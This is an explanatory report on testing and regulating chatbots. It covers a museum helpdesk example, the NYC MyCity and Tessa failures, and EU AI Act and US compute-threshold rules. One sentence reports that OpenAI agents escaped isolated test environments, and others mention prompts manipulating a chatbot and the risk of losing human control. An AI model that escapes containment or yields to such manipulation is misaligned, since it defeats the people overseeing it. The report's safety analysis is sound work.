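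The city added disclaimers, corrected some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. It later widened the range to cover city services in general. But the chatbot was now also leaving questions unanswered. The office reviewed 48 questions that it should have answered and found that it had not answered 23, including one about who the mayor was. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city had taken it down by 4 February.

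### Limits on users

Restricting a chatbot to staff, paying members or adults mainly lowers its reach. If the museum in the example limited its chatbot to members, and they had 5,000 conversations a year instead of 100,000, the expected harm would fall from €2,000 to €100. The probability of harm may fall too, because people who have given their names are less likely to attack the system.

The restriction does not protect the people it lets in, and it can raise the average severity if they are vulnerable. It may also let in more people than the operator intended. The researchers who built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, wanted to reach women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of a disorder but did not yet have one. A screening survey excluded people who already had one and told them where to find treatment. But *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*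 (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 210 of Tessa's 2,409 users completed the survey. The rest reached Tessa through Facebook Messenger or text messages after seeing it on social media.

The museum can't use this control much. Its chatbot is for anyone who might visit, including children, and a login would drive away tourists who just want to know when the museum closes.

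### Limits on tools and data

Limits on tools are the museum's best protection against severe harm. Until somebody adds a tool, its chatbot can't act outside the conversation, so it can do harm only through what it tells people. This protection works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. For example, a clever prompt may get the chatbot to promise a refund that it has no way to issue.

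Limits on data are harder to get right because few organisations know exactly what is in their files. Lamchek and Trieu (2026), in *Risk Regulation of Generative AI*, studied trials of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search an organisation's documents, at two large Australian government units. In May and June 2024 they interviewed 14 people who had used the tool, managed its risks or written AI policy. Copilot was supposed to show employees only the documents they had permission to open. But years of human error and lax habits had already left some sensitive documents without proper protection, and Copilot made them easy to find.

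The agencies looked for such documents before the trial, but some may have remained, so they also told users how to report any they found. The museum has a much smaller version of this problem. If the contractor copies a whole shared drive into the chatbot's folder, visitors may be able to ask about staff rotas or the insured value of a painting, so somebody should read the list of files before release.

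Limiting the chatbot's files also doesn't control what users type. One person in the Australian study expected members of the public to give a government chatbot too much personal information, such as a tax number, because they trust the government.

Leaving a tool out is safer than putting a barrier around it. In July 2026, highly capable OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped test environments meant to isolate them, as the independent evaluator METR reported the following month. So a barrier that contains one model may not contain a stronger one.

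### Human review of answers

Harm can become much less likely if a competent person checks every answer before anyone acts on it. The Australian agencies relied on this control more than any other. They could not take Copilot apart or modify it, so they told employees to check what it produced. Several of Lamchek and Trieu's interviewees described the tool as "Copilot not auto-pilot".

Most of them thought the risk of spreading false information was low and easy to manage. For the uses they had in mind, that was reasonable. Someone who attended a meeting can usually spot a mistake in its summary. But the interviews also brought out several ways for review to fail:

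- An employee with hundreds of emails to answer may send Copilot's drafts unread.
- An inexperienced employee may not recognise a convincing but false answer to a technical question.
- Someone who uses an ordinary search engine judges the results at several points, by choosing which to open and which to trust, whereas Copilot leaves a single check at the end.

Better models can let more errors through, because people check less when the answers are usually right. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of answers and reviewers catch 90% of them, leaving errors in 1% of answers. If a new model makes errors in 2% of answers but reviewers relax and catch 30% of them, errors remain in 1.4%. These figures are invented. Lamchek and Trieu relied on the opinions of 14 people close to the project, during a trial of models that are now old, and did not measure how many errors got past reviewers.

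Usually, no employee checks a public chatbot's answers before people act on them. New York asked visitors to its MyCity page to do the checking themselves, telling them to "always double-check its information using the provided links" (THE CITY, 2024). Lamchek and Trieu object that people are supposed to be able to trust information from their government, so telling them to verify it makes little sense. A shopkeeper who could easily check the rule on tips would also have had little need for the chatbot.

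Lamchek and Trieu would instead have the operator moderate a government chatbot's answers before they go out, probably with human supervisors. At two minutes per conversation, this would take the museum more than 3,300 hours a year, the work of about two full-time employees, who could answer the questions themselves instead. A cheaper option is to pass only difficult conversations, such as refund disputes or those showing signs of distress, to a person. That works only if the system can recognise them, which the museum would have to test.

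### Logging and the power to withdraw

An operator that keeps and reads transcripts can find faults that its tests missed, and then correct the chatbot or take it offline. This lowers reach, because fewer people encounter the fault, but it comes too late to protect the first people affected.

Tessa's early history is good evidence that the method works. Chan and colleagues reviewed transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020, covering up to 52,129 user comments. Tessa mostly used prewritten replies then, and some were badly wrong for the conversation. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" It also praised a user who said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight.

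The team replaced much of the automatic praise with neutral wording and added replies for negative comments. In the 26,305 comments from 10 March onwards, the reviewers found only a few minor errors. The reading took at most 60 hours, not counting meetings or the time to make changes. The reviewers had no fixed standard for a bad reply and were checking their own team's work, so "minor" is their own judgement.

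In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Tessa was assumed to give only prewritten answers. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built it, told Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). But later in 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that generated new answers. NEDA says nobody told it about the change. Cass's chief executive says the change was part of NEDA's contract.

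In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its first answer mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it told her how quickly to lose weight and how much to cut her calories. NEDA at first claimed, in a statement published by Cheddar, that someone had hacked the chatbot, and insisted that the arrangement had allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming".

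A tester could have caught this in the upgraded version by asking Maxwell's opening question and a follow-up or two, but would have needed to know about eating disorders. As Maxwell pointed out, the advice might sound harmless to most people, so a general safety filter could easily have passed it.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the original version included an AI algorithm, and cites the "great qualities" reply as evidence. In Chan and colleagues' account, however, that reply was prewritten, and the algorithm, which detected whether a comment was positive or negative, was part of the solution. Prewritten answers prevent a chatbot from inventing a diet plan, but they can still be cruel in the wrong context.

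Rule-based chatbots can also work well. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high user satisfaction with JEM in everyday use, and notes that Tessa had shown benefits in a controlled trial. Satisfaction is weak evidence of safety, since people upset by a chatbot may not stay to fill in a survey.

NEDA had received warnings before Maxwell's. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity sent screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, and Cass's chief executive recalls a similar problem with a generated answer in early 2023. Each time, someone corrected the reply and Tessa stayed online. Both organisations should have realised, especially from the generated answer, that Tessa was no longer limited to prewritten text.

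NEDA disabled Tessa less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. New York kept its chatbot online for about 22 months after journalists first reported its illegal advice. According to The Markup (2024), Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had told a panel that an error like Air Canada's "can't happen to government". The city could have withdrawn the chatbot at any time but had promised to fix it instead.

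The museum should therefore decide before release which faults would require taking its chatbot offline, and who can switch it off at weekends. It also needs to keep a phone line or a staffed inbox. NEDA was closing its human helpline when Tessa failed, so people who might have used either had fewer places to get help.

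## Risk tiers assigned by intended use: the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the testing that a chatbot needs before release depends mainly on what its provider intends it for, and hardly at all on how well its limits hold. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and releases it under their own name. For the helpdesk chatbot, this is probably the museum, even though a contractor developed it.

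The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. This scheme is slightly misleading because one chatbot can be subject to duties from two levels at once, so providers do better to work through the relevant articles in order.

### The classification, step by step

Article 5 bans nine practices outright. The two bans that matter most for chatbots concern harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or a disability. Both cover effects as well as aims, so a company could break the law with a chatbot that deceives lonely users into serious harm, even if it only wanted them to keep chatting. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

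If no ban applies, the provider checks whether the system is high-risk under Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. That product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified what counts as a safety component. A system that only assists users or adds convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. If the museum put a chatbot in its lift to tell visitors what is on each floor, the chatbot wouldn't be a safety component, because a wrong answer would only send someone to the wrong gallery. If it also handled emergency calls from people stuck between floors, it probably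 would be.

Software can be a safety component even if its manufacturer describes its purpose in harmless terms. A law-firm article, Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. This software is a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even if the manufacturer describes its purpose as efficiency.

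A system can also be high-risk under Article 6(2) because of its use. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It does not list customer service, companionship or emotional support, and being a chatbot does not by itself make a system high-risk.

Even a system with a listed use can leave the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The provider must intend it to do at least one of the following:

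- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III

This exemption never covers a system that profiles people, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of their personal data, for example to predict how well they will do a job. A chatbot that tells job applicants a reference is missing could qualify for the exemption, but one that scores their answers could not.

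A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept these duties. The duties do not apply to a provider that thinks its chatbot falls outside Annex III altogether. The museum therefore has no duty under Article 6 to record why it considers its helpdesk low-risk, and if it is wrong, a regulator may have no document that shows the mistake.

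Article 50 applies to every tier. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026) suggests a notice at the start of the conversation and a visible icon. It lists exceptions for simple automatic replies, tools that help a human representative who gives the final answer, and internal assistants for trained staff. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

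These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission published *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) to explain them. None of them requires a safety test. The law firm Jones Walker points out in *Label Me This* (2026) that a label shows how content was made but not whether it is true. For example, even a perfect notice above the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares would not have corrected the answer, and Jake Moffatt would still have lost his refund.

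### The tests that high-risk status brings

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems and are set out in Articles 8 to 27, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Most of the testing requirements are in Articles 9 and 15.

Under Article 9, the provider must set metrics and probability thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them before release to show that it performs consistently. The provider must also evaluate the risks from foreseeable misuse and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to manipulate the system's output. For a chatbot, this would in practice mean something like the safeguard tests described earlier.

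The Act does not set the thresholds or the number of test cases, and a test with too few cases can miss a high error rate. Suppose the museum wants a chatbot to screen job applicants and decides in advance that it may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified people. Staff run it on 200 old applications from people they judged to be qualified, and it rejects four, or 2%. The true rate is probably below about 4.5% (at 95% confidence), so the chatbot passes. If it had wrongly rejected one of only 50 applications, the observed rate would still be 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 9%. If staff had judged the old applications unfairly, neither test would reveal it.

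Technical standards were supposed to settle such details. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A provider that wants to prepare now has to choose its own methods and hope they match the later standards.

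For most Annex III uses, the provider also judges its own results. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 notes that biometrics is currently the only Annex III area where outside assessment bodies are needed under the Act. A museum with a high-risk screening chatbot would have far more to test than one with a helpdesk chatbot, but it would not need an independent tester.

### Who decides what a chatbot is for

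The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's own documents and marketing. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use outside that purpose which ordinary human behaviour could easily bring about. The term covers people acting in good faith as well as attackers, so it would include a visitor who tells the museum's helpdesk about a divorce. But foreseeable misuse does not put a chatbot on the Annex III list, and Article 9 requires providers to evaluate misuse only if a system is already high-risk. This is a serious weakness for chatbots whose main danger comes from unplanned uses, because the classification misses that danger and Article 9 then does not require providers to look for it.

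The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would at least make the definition harder to exploit. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and its materials do not consistently limit the system's uses or exclude high-risk ones, the intended purpose includes those high-risk uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable.

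A disclaimer alone is not enough either. If a company advertises its assistant with a video of a manager using it to rank job applicants, forbidding recruitment in the terms of service does not keep the assistant out of the high-risk tier. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across everything the company publishes about the product.

Law firms have read the draft similarly. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* also warns that marketing can override a disclaimer, and the Mondaq article on the draft describes the provider's stated purpose as the main basis for classification under Annex III. On both readings, the provider determines the intended purpose, not the user.

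The Act starts with the purpose the provider intends for a chatbot, because a provider can't test before release for a purpose that somebody will choose next year. There is also a case for judging a chatbot by what its user does with it, since a user can turn a general assistant into a recruiting tool. Article 25 allows for this: an organisation that later chooses a different purpose can take on the provider's duties.

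Paragraph 12 may not remain in its present form. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company could argue that the legal definition covers the uses a provider has specified, and that a provider who does not mention recruitment has not specified it. In September 2026 the Commission's help site still presented the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as a draft. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of the year as the expected deadline for a final version.

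The draft would also require less of providers than OpenAI proposed in 2022, when it offered continued checks for misuse as a condition of exemption. Paragraph 12 covers only what providers publish, so a company with consistent documents could stay in a low tier without ever checking what its users do.

### Classifying five chatbots

Applying these rules to five chatbots gives very different amounts of testing, and the differences do not always follow the danger.

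| Chatbot | Likely tier | Tests due under the AI Act | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum helpdesk | Transparency duties only | None | Very little |
| The same chatbot, screening job applicants | High-risk (Annex III) | Full high-risk tests, which the provider assesses | Who the provider is |
| General assistant | High-risk unless its materials consistently exclude high-risk uses | None, or full tests for every high-risk use | Whether paragraph 12 survives |
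| Companion app | Transparency duties only, if Article 5 does not ban it | None | Where persuasion becomes illegal manipulation |
| Therapy chatbot sold as a medical device | High-risk (Annex I), if it needs an outside assessment | Full high-risk tests, which an outside body assesses | Its class under medical-device law |

The museum's helpdesk is easy to classify because the museum describes one narrow job for it, and Annex III doesn't list that job. The rented model may be able to rank job applicants, but the museum doesn't offer the chatbot for that purpose.

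Now the museum's personnel office uses the same chatbot to screen applicants for gallery attendant jobs. It asks about their experience, scores the answers and passes on the best candidates. The model's parameters have not changed, but the system goes from no required tests to the full set. This is a strong argument for classifying by use, since a test of the model's capabilities would give the same result before and after the switch. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, because scoring applicants is profiling. If the chatbot took calls and judged from applicants' voices how nervous they were, the museum might also break the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

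The general assistant is the hardest to classify, and under paragraph 12 its classification has large consequences. If its provider consistently excludes recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and every other use on the list, the Act requires no safety tests of the assistant as a system, although the developer of its model has separate duties that depend on capability. If the provider's materials don't consistently exclude these uses, the assistant is high-risk for all of them, and each needs its own thresholds, because a test showing that an assistant ranks job applicants fairly is no evidence that it marks exams fairly. Rewriting some web pages to exclude these uses is much cheaper than running all the tests, so most providers will presumably do that.

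The same regulator should handle most of these cases, because the 2026 amendment generally puts the EU's AI Office, rather than national authorities, in charge of supervision when one company makes both the model and the assistant.

The Act does not require safety tests for a companion app, because companionship is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation may apply to the worst products, but a regulator would have to show that the app distorted people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A regulator will usually be able to show this only after people have used the app for some time.

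A small change to the app can determine whether the Act requires the full tests. An app that analyses a user's voice to detect sadness is an emotion recognition system, which Annex III lists, so its provider would have to run them. An app that detects the same sadness from typed messages is not an emotion recognition system, because the Act's definition covers only inferences from biometric data such as a face or a voice, even though the app may be just as persuasive and its user just as lonely.

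The therapy chatbot is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it usually does for software that informs treatment decisions. Under the 2026 amendment, that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, so the company doesn't need a separate procedure. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that companies don't have to meet the same requirement twice.

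But whether software is a medical device also depends largely on how its maker describes it. If the company stops advertising a treatment for depression and sells a "wellbeing companion" instead, the product may no longer fall under the medical-device rules and may end up in the same tier as the companion app. The model, the written instructions and many of the users could stay the same. A regulator can disregard the new name if the rest of the marketing still promises treatment, but a careful company will remove those promises too.

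The charity's night-line chatbot for distressed teenagers would probably need no tests either, because the charity doesn't claim to diagnose or treat anyone. The charity would have to tell callers that they are talking to an AI. Tests might be required if the chatbot sorted callers by urgency, since Annex III covers some kinds of emergency triage.

### How a tier changes, and when the duties begin

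A chatbot can move up a tier if its purpose changes. Under Article 25, an organisation that turns a lower-tier system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. If a contractor had sold the helpdesk chatbot under its own name, the museum would become the provider when its personnel office started using it to screen applicants. The same might happen if a manager pasted applications into a general assistant whose maker had excluded recruitment, though few managers would realise it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

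Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must give the new one enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a contractor who never agreed to support recruitment, but it could leave the museum with a full set of tests to run and nobody obliged to help.

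The EU can also change the list. The Commission must review Annex III every year, and Article 7 lets it add, amend or remove uses through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. However, the Commission can add a use only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Companionship fits none of the eight, so Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to add ordinary companion apps. Article 112 requires the Commission to report on the need for new areas by August 2028 and every four years after that.

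Most of these differences have not yet taken effect. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The 2026 amendment moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. Until then, even the screening chatbot does not have to pass any high-risk tests under the Act, although medical-device law already applies to the therapy chatbot. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another delay if the standards are late again.

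Article 111 exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin, unless its design later changes significantly. If the museum starts screening applicants in November 2027, it can skip the high-risk tests until the chatbot's design changes significantly, but a gallery that introduces a different chatbot for the same job in January 2028 must run them all. The exemption rewards an early launch, and it may discourage the museum from making improvements that would bring the chatbot under the rules. Systems for public authorities, which could include a city-run museum's chatbot, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

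### The objection that a chatbot has no single purpose

In *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), the legal scholar Natali Helberger and the media researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos argued that the draft Act suited generative AI badly. Developers do not build a system like ChatGPT for one context or set of conditions, and an enormous number of people can use it with very little skill. Its purpose therefore depends on the user and can change from one conversation to the next, so the provider has no definite use on which to base a risk classification before release. Helberger and Diakopoulos preferred a continuing duty to look for and reduce broader risks, similar to the EU's rules for very large online platforms.

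Parliament and the Council addressed part of this objection in the final Act. As European Parliament Research explains, the EU now regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, so the developer of a powerful model has duties even if the model has no specific purpose. But those duties apply only to the model and do not require anyone to test how the finished chatbot, with its instructions, filters and memory, responds to a person who confides in it.

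The 2026 amendment comes closer to what Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted for the largest services. If an AI system is a very large online platform or search engine, or is built into one, regulators start with the risk assessments and audits that platform law already requires. Those assessments cover the service as people actually use it. A companion app with a few hundred thousand devoted users would be much too small to qualify.

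Article 25 works reasonably well when an organisation chooses a new purpose for a system, because that organisation can then take over the testing. It does not work for private users. If a teenager starts using a general assistant as a therapist, the teenager does not become its provider and the company has not changed its stated purpose, so the use triggers no tests even though it is foreseeable.

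Paragraph 12 answers the objection only formally. It treats a general assistant as intended for every high-risk purpose its provider hasn't excluded, so providers no longer benefit from vague marketing. But Helberger and Diakopoulos are still right on this point, because a provider can exclude those purposes by writing better documents, and emotional support isn't on the high-risk list.

The new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent depends on more than intended use. From 2 December 2026 it will apply to systems with that purpose, and also to any system that makes such images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and lacks adequate safeguards. The same test covers child sexual abuse material. Suppose the museum adds a feature that puts a visitor's photograph into a painting. Its purpose is innocent, but a pupil on a school trip could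 upload a classmate's photograph and choose a nude painting. If the result is realistic, the museum can't defend itself by citing the feature's intended use. It needs to know whether its safeguards work, which it can learn only by testing them.

The EU could write a similar rule for conversations, perhaps covering any chatbot that reproducibly encourages self-harm in foreseeable use, whatever its provider says it is for. This rule would be harder to draft, because people disagree more about which conversations are harmful than about which pictures show nudity. Testing for compliance need not be expensive for the museum, though. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one attempt out of ten, 30 independent attempts have about a 96% chance of revealing it. Finding much rarer failures would take far larger tests.

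## Risk tiers assigned by capability

The museum's helpdesk and the online pharmacy's chatbot can run on the same model. A law that sorts systems by use puts them in different tiers regardless of what that model can do. Some laws also sort models by capability, because a few kinds of harm depend much more on what a model can do than on what it is deployed for. If a model can help an amateur plan a serious cyberattack, anyone who gets past the helpdesk's instructions can get that help, even though the museum only meant the helpdesk to answer questions about tickets.

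Assigning tiers by model capability also makes the developer responsible for testing, so a model that many helpdesks rent can be tested once for all of them. Developers are usually the only ones who can test a model properly, because they have its parameters, its training records and often a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests.

### The EU's line at 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, separate from its tiers for systems. Developers in the lower tier mostly have to do paperwork. They must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes these risks as specific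 to the most advanced models and capable of significantly affecting the EU market. Only developers in the upper tier have to evaluate their models for such risks.

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which benchmarks and other technical tools can establish. The Commission can also place a model there, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers).

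The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. A developer can learn this well before training ends, because developers plan and reserve computing power in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*).

A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it has to show that, exceptionally, its model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. If the arguments are not well enough supported, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the case must rest on the model's capabilities, so a promise to rent the model only to museums would presumably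 fail.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* start with the number of parameters, the data and the training compute. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

### Working out the compute

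Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

The formula gives 7.5 × 10²² for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. This matches an example from the Commission's guidelines reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

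Now take two larger models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- With 70 billion parameters, the estimate is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's line.
- With 400 billion parameters, it is 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

Both are far above 10²³, the Commission's rough threshold for counting a language model as general-purpose. The smaller model would cross the upper threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The total number of parameters can also be misleading, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the larger model used 40 billion per token, its training compute would be about 3.6 × 10²⁴, and it would also fall below the upper threshold.

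Suppose the museum's contractor can rent either model. If it rents the larger one, the developer must already have evaluated it for systemic risks, and the museum benefits from the tests without paying for them. If it rents the smaller one, the contractor is entitled to documentation, but the Act doesn't oblige anyone to check whether the model could help with an attack. The contractor can look up which models are in the upper tier, because the Commission has to publish a list of them.

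The museum's own duties are the same in both cases, and neither developer has to check the chatbot's answers about step-free entrances.

A contractor that trains a rented model further can become the provider of a new model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute. Few contractors will come near it. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of museum documents would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, and the threshold would be 50,000 times higher. But even harmless further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so a contractor can use little compute, stay in the same tier, and still undo some of the safety that the developer tested.

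### What the upper tier has to test

Article 55 requires developers in the upper tier to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft and attack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have a transition period. The amendment that delayed the rules for high-risk systems did not change the timetable for these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

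Enforcement is much newer. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later that month it sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It was still reviewing the answers in October, and a request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law (Arab 48, 2026, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*).

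A separate document, which independent experts wrote and developers can choose to sign, covers how thorough the evaluations should be. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Developers that haven't signed must still comply with Article 55 and show their compliance in some other way. Signing doesn't prove compliance. Only formal European standards can create a legal presumption of compliance, and European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

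The safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For each risk, the developer has to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could, and test the model with tools like those it will have once released. It must also test how well the safeguards withstand attack, to the extent that its case for release depends on them. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days enough for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must normally run evaluations as well. A developer can do without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the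 extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

That is much more than anyone would ask of a helpdesk, and most of it has little to do with one. Under the chapter, signatories should consider risks to public mental health when they draw up their own lists, and they must report serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. But the four compulsory risks don't include one vulnerable person getting a terrible answer. The chapter also applies only to models, although developers should consider the systems that people are likely to build on them.

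### Lighter evaluation under the Code

During development, signatories run what the Code calls "lighter-touch" evaluations between full assessments, because a full assessment before every small change would be wasteful. These can be automated question sets, and they don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation. The developer decides in advance what will trigger them, such as a certain amount of training compute, a date or a wider group of users. If the results are worrying, the developer has to look more closely. The developer must still do a full assessment before release.

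The Code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. It must not expect the harm to come about in a materially different way. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as in tools or safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

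If a model passes for one risk, its developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators for that risk or give independent researchers free access to the model to study that risk after release. If it passes for all the risks, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the EU's AI Office. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the report either. It must still carry out its own assessment and justify the comparison to the AI Office, so the Code mainly reduces outside scrutiny.

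This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work. If a developer releases a slightly cheaper version of a model that outsiders tested in March, a second round in May would probably reveal very little. But the earlier model can qualify without anyone having shown it to be safe. It only needs to have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. That is much weaker evidence of safety than a full evaluation.

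Small differences can also add up. The developer of an exempted model still completes an assessment and submits a report, so that model can apparently serve as the comparison for the next one. If ten successive models were each 2% better than the one before at some dangerous task, the tenth would be about 22% better than the original, which might be the only one outsiders had tested. The AI Office could object that the gains were no longer minor, but only if it noticed the pattern. A rule that compared each new model with the last one outsiders had tested would avoid this problem.

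### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Its most extensive duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The 400-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, so it is in the EU's upper tier but outside California's law.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't prescribe any particular test. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to use any. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the framework must also cover models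 the company uses only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues add that it isn't yet clear exactly what would count as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same compute threshold and the same emphasis on large developers and published frameworks. The RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. Its fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

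| Law | Compute line | Testing | What the developer discloses | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10²⁵ | Evaluations, including adversarial tests | Under the Code, a report to the AI Office and often a public summary | Usually required under the Code |
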